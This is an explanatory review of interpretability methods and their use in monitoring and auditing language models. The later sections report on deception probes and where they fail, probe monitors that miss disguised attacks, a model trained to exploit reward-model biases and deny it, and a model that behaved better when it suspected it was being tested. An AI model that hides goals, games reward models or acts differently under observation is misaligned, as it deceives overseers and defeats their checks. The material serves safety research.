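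Geiger and colleagues first tested a small network on a task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The network had to answer "true" if w matched x and y matched z, or if neither pair matched. For example, the correct answer is "true" for AABB and ABCD but "false" for ABCC. The natural algorithm computes whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the results.

In the first layer of a network with 16 units per layer, the learned subspaces for these two comparisons reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, while a search over groups of individual units reached only 60%. An algorithm that stored only the first object's identity scored about 50%, the chance level. Geiger and colleagues also tried to find that identity inside the subspace for w = x, and again did no better than chance. The network had apparently computed the comparison itself by the first layer.

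In a test with a different outcome, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "car" instead of "taxi". Swaps in the subspaces for two variables, whether the sentences contain a negation and whether one word implies the other, reached 100% accuracy. But the subspace for the second variable split almost perfectly into one part for each word, so BERT had probably not yet computed the relation between the words at that layer. The swaps worked because moving both words across also moves the relation between them.

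Perfect interchange accuracy can therefore overstate how much a layer has computed. The reported accuracies are also the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to learn the rotation. When Geiger and colleagues applied the method to random networks, accuracy was no better than chance in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Like an unrestricted mapping, a rotation of a large enough space can find structure that training did not put there. Trying to split the subspace is a useful check, in addition to the usual tests with new inputs and random networks.

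Méloux and colleagues call this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers propose an algorithm before looking for it in the network. The strategy cannot reveal an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

### Tracing a circuit back from a probe

An attribution graph normally starts from the logit of an output token and works backwards. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) start instead from a probe's score, S = θ·x, where θ is the probe's direction and x is the residual stream. They call this concept-targeted attribution. The rest of the method is the same.

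For each concept, the researchers used a difference-of-means direction from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples as the probe. They generally chose the layer where the average score for positive examples rose most steeply, rather than the layer where the probe was most accurate. For each prompt, they built one graph for the probe's score and another for the next token's logit. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the logit's graph, or in both.

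These are the results for two concepts in the small model Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Probe only | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Output only | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Shared | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

The toxicity results show a double dissociation. Removing the probe-only features cut the score by 60% without changing any next token, while removing the output-only features changed every next token but barely changed the score. For truthfulness, removing the probe-only features had a smaller effect on the score and also changed a quarter of next tokens.

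In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe-only features lowered the toxicity score from 0.43 to −0.10 and again changed no next tokens. The truthfulness score did not change, but that model's truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, so there was hardly any signal to trace.

Palit and colleagues' conclusion that knowing and saying depend on distinct circuits is too strong, because some features are shared. Removing about 166 shared features lowered Gemma's toxicity score more than removing about 190 probe-only features did, and it changed 38% of next tokens. The way the researchers chose the features also favours finding separate circuits. A feature counts as probe-only when it has too little influence on the next token to survive pruning in the output's graph, so we would expect removing it to leave that token unchanged. The interventions confirm that the graphs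 sorted the features well.

The toxicity result doesn't show that Gemma ignores toxicity. The features may affect later words, or matter when a user asks whether a remark is offensive. They may also lower the top token's logit without changing which token ranks first. A better test of whether the model uses a concept would measure an output that should depend on it. Tiwari and colleagues did this by asking a larger Gemma model to answer "True" or "False". Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the output flipped some answers.

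Concept-targeted attribution may be most useful for finding out what a probe detects. Palit and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on pairs of toxic and detoxified sentences about the same topic, so that it would detect intent to harm. But most of the signal came from two features in the first layer, one that responds to insults about people's intelligence and one that responds to strong swear words and slurs. A prominent feature in the truthfulness graphs responds to place names, and one for reasoning responds to questions that offer two options. These features suggest that the probes rely partly on vocabulary and question format, which the probes' accuracy alone would not reveal.

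### Decoding an activation by its effects

The logit lens works poorly in layers that use a different format from the last one. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. In this case it records how much each coordinate of the final residual stream changes when a coordinate at an earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers compute

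J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where ℓ is the layer, t is the token position of the change, and t′ is that position or a later one. The average runs over all such positions in 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. They then decode an activation h with

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, W_U converts the result to logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The top words are those the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later.

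The averaging removes effects that depend on the context. Suppose moving along direction A raises the logit of "spider" by 2 in one passage and by 1 in another, while moving along direction B raises it by 4 in one and lowers it by 4 in the other. The average effect is 1.5 for A and 0 for B, so the lens detects A and misses B, although B had a larger effect in both passages.

To test the lens, Gurnee and colleagues used prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Each word has its own direction in the lens. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, these swaps produced the predicted answer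 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". If so, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the animal before it worked out the number.

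The researchers also used the lens to analyze ordinary probes. For each unstated concept, they fitted a difference-of-means direction and split it into a combination of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it gave the predicted answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the lens part at its original value. Most of the direction such a probe finds may therefore have little effect on the answer.

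One of their experiments shows that whether a model uses decodable information can depend on the task. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed the word "Spanish" about equally often whatever the researchers then asked for. When they swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French", the model said the language was "French" and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered "Victor Hugo" instead of "García Márquez". But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.

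### What the lens misses

The lens can miss information that a model uses. When the model broke lines at a fixed width, no numbers appeared in the lens, although the model needed some estimate of the line's length. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model had to report the character count instead, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65.

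The basic lens is also limited to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how the concepts it lists relate to one another. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and in the last few layers the lens mainly shows the next token. Gurnee and colleagues haven't explained how a concept comes to appear in the lens, so a circuit analyst would still need to find the components that put it there.

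Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain why some concepts appear and others don't. They show that the strength of a direction v in the lens is the product of three quantities:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = (average size of effect) × (consistency across later tokens) × (consistency across contexts)

A direction with a large effect can therefore disappear from the lens if that effect keeps changing. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt that says "today is opposite day", which changes how the model must process everything after it. They also prove that a direction can be strong in the lens whether it explains much or little of the variance in the activations, so the fact that the lens explains under 10% of the variance in Claude isn't a sign that the lens is unimportant. However, the average Jacobian may not resemble the Jacobian for a particular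 prompt, so confirming a reading still requires an intervention on that prompt.

The lens may also work less well in small models. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In Claude, this lens was better than the logit lens at revealing known intermediate concepts but worse at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how these results depend on model size. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, accepts the main findings but expects the lens to be a useful but limited tool for tasks such as generating hypotheses about unusual behaviour.

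Later versions change which positions go into the average. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the lens improves considerably when it uses only the 10–20% of positions where the effects are strongest. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes another version, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, that filters out noisy positions.

### An order of work for one study

Hu and colleagues set out principles for getting from a measurement to a mechanism. They expect researchers to return to earlier questions and don't prescribe a fixed sequence. The order below is for a study that begins with a probe, and it puts the easiest checks first. The example is again a researcher who wants to know how a language model judges whether statements are true.

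1. She settles how to measure the behaviour, here by the gap between the logits of "True" and "False", and how to ablate and patch. She tries a second reasonable method on a small sample. If the two methods give opposite results, she should find out why before going on.

2. She trains a probe on balanced statements and tests it on new topics, with an untrained network for comparison. If accuracy is low, she should try other layers, other tokens and a nonlinear probe. If the probe works for capitals but not for arithmetic, she should narrow her claim to the property it does track. She also traces the probe's score back to its features, and if these mostly respond to place names, she needs better statements.

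3. She checks whether the property depends on a few units or on a wider population. If a new probe does just as well without the most selective units, she should intervene on a direction or subspace. If a handful of units is enough, she can study them individually.

4. She swaps the decoded part between true and false statements and leaves everything else unchanged. If the gap moves as predicted, the model uses something in that subspace. If the gap doesn't move, she should look for copies of the information and check whether later layers rebuild it. If these checks also find nothing, she should stop and report that the property is decodable but that she has no evidence of its use. If the swap has a larger effect than replacing the layer's whole activation vector, it may be working through a dormant pathway, and she should look for a different subspace.

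5. She writes down rival accounts of what the subspace does and tests them on pairs of statements for which they predict different answers. She also tries to split the subspace into parts for the city and the country. If this works, the model may not have reached a verdict by that layer, and she should look later in the network. If two accounts fit equally well, she can say that the subspace matters but not what it does.

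6. She finds out which components write to the subspace and which later ones depend on it. Suppose she thinks that certain heads bring the city to the end of the statement, where an MLP block compares it with the capital. Blocking those heads should then remove the verdict from the block's output as well as change the answer. If the verdict is still decodable there, the city probably has another route, and her diagram is incomplete. Blocking two routes separately and then together can show whether either is enough.

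7. She repeats the main tests with other prompts and, if possible, with separately trained models. If different components carry out the same algorithm, she should state her conclusion in terms of the algorithm. If the algorithm changes too, her conclusion applies only to the models and prompts she tested, and she should return to the third step to see whether a different kind of unit, direction or subspace gives a more stable account.

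## Which approach helps more in monitoring and auditing language models?

Which approach helps more depends on whether the aim is to detect a state, change behaviour or explain it. Detecting a state, such as an intention to deceive, requires a signal that predicts it reliably on the inputs the model will meet, and population decoding has so far been more useful for this. Changing behaviour requires an intervention that works and has few side effects, and it is still hard to do better than a well-written prompt. Explaining why a model did something requires evidence about causes inside it. Circuit analysis has the most to offer here, but few audits have tested it.

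### Probes for deception

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained a probe on simple statements of fact. The model processed each statement twice, once after being instructed to pretend to be honest and once after being instructed to pretend to be deceptive. The researchers left out the last five tokens, so the training data included "The blue whale is the" but not the word that made the statement true or false, and the probe had to learn the effect of the instruction.

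Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) recount in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that this probe achieved an AUROC above 0.96 on tests for deception such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance.

A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless answers, the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) traced part of this success to an error in the released code. The code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens in all the harmless answers, but an answer's score is the average over its tokens. After they corrected this, the share of deceptive answers caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

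Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The AUROC averaged 0.689 and ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. But when they trained a separate probe on part of each set and tested it on the rest of that set, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten. Nearly every kind of deception was therefore linearly decodable, but a direction learned from the general recipe often failed to detect it.

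The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. Choosing the best wording for each set raised the average score to 0.797. The researchers made that choice after seeing the scores, so that average shows what a well-matched probe might achieve. They recommend building separate probes for specific threats, which works only if the developer knows which threats to expect.

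In most of these tests, a prompt gave the model a reason to deceive. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. They kept only examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, because otherwise the model might have given a false answer automatically, without believing anything to the contrary.

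Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. For the probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions, it fell from 0.85 on lies the model was prompted to tell to 0.52 on lies it was trained to tell. The probe's AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in balanced accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the model. A second probe reads the activations while the model answers "did you lie?", and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but the choice of examples favoured it.

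When a prompt rather than training produced the same secretive behaviour about gender, the first probe was again at chance, while the second scored 0.85. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one of many tools in an audit, but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Accurate for the wrong reason

A monitor can succeed by reading a signal that the model does not use to produce the behaviour. Suppose 95% of the lies in a probe's training data break an instruction, while 95% of the honest answers follow one. A probe that detects only broken instructions will be 95% accurate on that data, but it will usually be wrong when the instructions call for lies. The choice of training data created the link between lying and disobedience, and the model's computation does not have to preserve it. A signal that the model uses to lie is less likely to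 disappear, although the model may be able to produce the same answer without it.

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues found in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) that many lie detectors rely on such links. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it.

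Another test used personas such as a flat-earther. At first, the false answers followed a persona prompt and the true ones followed a neutral prompt, so a probe could separate them by detecting the prompt. The researchers then put both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt. The table shows how well probes on Llama 3.3 70B ranked true answers above false ones.

| How researchers trained the probe | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
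|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Asking "Did you lie?" (Cooney and colleagues) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Representation engineering (Zou and colleagues) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| True and false facts in a chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

In the last column, the four older probes scored far below 0.5, the level expected from chance. They ranked most pairs backwards, as a detector of obedience would.

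For the new probe, von Klinski and colleagues added training questions that came with instructions to answer wrongly. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. The result for personas is better evidence, since no personas appeared in the training data. Other misleading signals probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for known misleading signals, but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a persona prompt.

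The persona results also depend on what one wants to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count a role-played falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because the user sees the same false content whether or not the model is playing a role. Someone looking for an intention to deceive might prefer a probe that doesn't flag role-played falsehoods.

### Monitoring a deployed model

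Google DeepMind has deployed probes for a different purpose, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes their development on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. The researchers estimate that using a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check each request.

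Kramár and colleagues trained most of the probes on short prompts and tested them on much longer ones, some with about a million tokens. A simple linear probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a short attack in a long prompt barely changes the result. If 100 tokens score +10 and 900,000 score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The probe they selected takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages as its output.

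| Classifier | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to check | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to check | 0.2% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Linear probe, average score | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |

The overall error covers nine kinds of test data and gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic, because real attacks are rare. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the language models Flash and Pro both have a lower overall error than any probe, although they write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models. The differences are small and the uncertainty is large.

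Looking for the highest score can cause false alarms. One version that used the single highest-scoring tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but the training cost 22 times as much. Every classifier still missed some attacks whose purpose was disguised. In one set of these attacks, the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%.

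In the best arrangement, the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When Flash handled about 8% of requests, the combination had a lower error than the probe or Flash alone. A version costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash. The error bars overlap here too. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research digest, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use this arrangement.

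### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make better monitors, using 113 classification tasks that ranged from spotting front-page headlines to recognising basketball players. SAEs might help because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should have fewer chances to pick up irrelevant signals than one that uses thousands of units.

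Researchers tested whether adding sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes to a set of five ordinary methods improved performance. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and having SAE probes as an option slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes did not help on average when data were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered test inputs, such as text in another language, ordinary logistic regression usually generalised better than SAE probes.

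Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a similar result in 2025 when they tried to detect harmful requests. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features together did well on new prompts similar to the training data, but they did clearly worse than a plain linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

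They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, and it too did worse on unfamiliar prompts than a probe on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. A property can matter for monitoring without contributing much to an accurate reconstruction. The model may also lack a single concept of harmful intent, and the linear probe may combine many related ones.

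The SAE was useful for checking the data. Its features showed that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before comparing the methods, so the linear probe also benefited from the SAE. But Kantamneni and colleagues were able to find similar faults with simpler methods.

### Changing what a model does

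Researchers can steer a model by adding a direction to its activations or by writing an instruction in the prompt. *AxBench* (2025) compares these methods with fine-tuning on 500 concepts and reports that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". Its score is the harmonic mean of three ratings, for expressing the concept, writing fluently and following the original request. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/0.5) = 1. A method therefore gains little by forcing a concept into an answer that no longer addresses the question.

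SAEs have since done better. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose and name the features, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The original result may therefore reflect how researchers pick features as much as the features themselves.

Other steering methods have improved too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports a method that beat every other form of activation steering in all 12 settings tested. On AxBench it scored 75–151% higher than difference-of-means steering, but lower than prompting. It beat prompting in all three models on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that imitates the effect of a prompt on the activations. It beat prompting on two parts of AxBench, although on one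 of them the answers became noticeably less relevant. Combining a prompt with steering also made models follow instructions more accurately than a prompt alone, though it made the output of some models somewhat less coherent.

These rankings depend on the benchmark. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that AxBench took its concepts from SAE features, which are often very specific. One would expect that to help SAEs, so their poor initial result is more striking. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench checks for side effects only in fluency and instruction following. A method could score well and still make a model less safe in some unrelated way.

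None of these methods requires identifying a circuit. A researcher can find a direction that makes a model more truthful without knowing which components write to or read from that direction, but finding it doesn't explain why the model was untruthful before.

### Explaining behaviour in an audit

An auditor can't rely only on asking a model about its goals. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B about four behaviours that nobody had trained it to show, such as inventing citations, and it falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%.

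In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to deny doing so. Four teams then looked for the model's hidden goal, and three found it using SAE features, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. But an ordinary search by meaning also worked well as a baseline for this task. The exercise therefore shows that SAE features can help an auditor, but not that they are necessary.

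Lindsey and colleagues gave a more specific explanation by drawing attribution graphs for a model with the same kind of hidden goal. Features for the reward models' biases were tied to the model's representation of itself as the assistant, which helps explain why the goal affected so many kinds of answer. However, the researchers already knew the goal, so this was a test of the method on a known case.

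Anthropic also used features in its 2025 safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes said that it seemed to be taking a test, so it might have been behaving well only for that reason. When researchers suppressed internal representations connected with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on recognising the test, which the researchers could not have established from its answers alone. They intervened on directions in activation space and did not need a full circuit.

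Tools for such work take a lot of resources to build. *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's set of interpretability tools for the Gemma models, required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. The company offers it for auditing and debugging AI agents, among other uses, even though its own team had made SAE research a lower priority in 2025.

### The dispute over priorities

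Laura Hiscott and Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of *Representation Engineering*, argue against circuit research in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking each molecule. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and Hiscott and Hendrycks doubt that anyone can compress its behaviour into an explanation short enough to understand. Such an explanation would leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

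Hendrycks and Hiscott would put fewer resources into circuit analysis and more into representation engineering. They also cite a study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which months of circuit analysis produced a partial explanation of how the model did a task. The explanation held less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

A defender of circuits can reply that an auditor usually wants to explain one behaviour, which takes far less work than summarizing the whole model. The argument about unusual cases also applies to top-down methods. A single direction for honesty simplifies even more than a circuit does, and the lie detectors above failed mostly in unfamiliar situations. Hendrycks and Hiscott could answer that a developer can retrain a failed probe in minutes, while a failed circuit may have taken months to produce.

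Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argues for a pragmatic approach that judges each method by what it achieves on real models. He and his colleagues applied this standard to SAEs, reasoning that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make something possible that simpler methods do not. When SAEs performed worse than linear probes, the team moved on to other work but kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling failures. A pragmatist can accept much of Hendrycks and Hiscott's evidence about SAEs without ruling out circuit analysis, since the best tool may differ between problems.

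Leo Gao, another interpretability researcher, defends the ambitious goal of finding circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. He expects deep understanding to remain useful as models change, whereas a method that works on today's models may stop working on later ones. The deception probes are a good example for his argument, because their AUROC above 0.96 looked like practical progress, but tests on other kinds of deception soon produced much lower scores.

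Nanda's best argument is that ambitious research needs a way to measure its progress. Smith and colleagues, including Nanda, doubt that models contain a single set of true concepts. Barez and colleagues warn that partial or mistaken explanations can give people false confidence in a model's safety.

Researchers could test Gao's view by checking whether circuit analysis can predict where a monitor will fail. Palit and colleagues took a step towards this by tracing a toxicity probe back to features for swear words and insults. Their result suggests that the probe would miss a politely worded threat, which a developer could check before relying on the probe.
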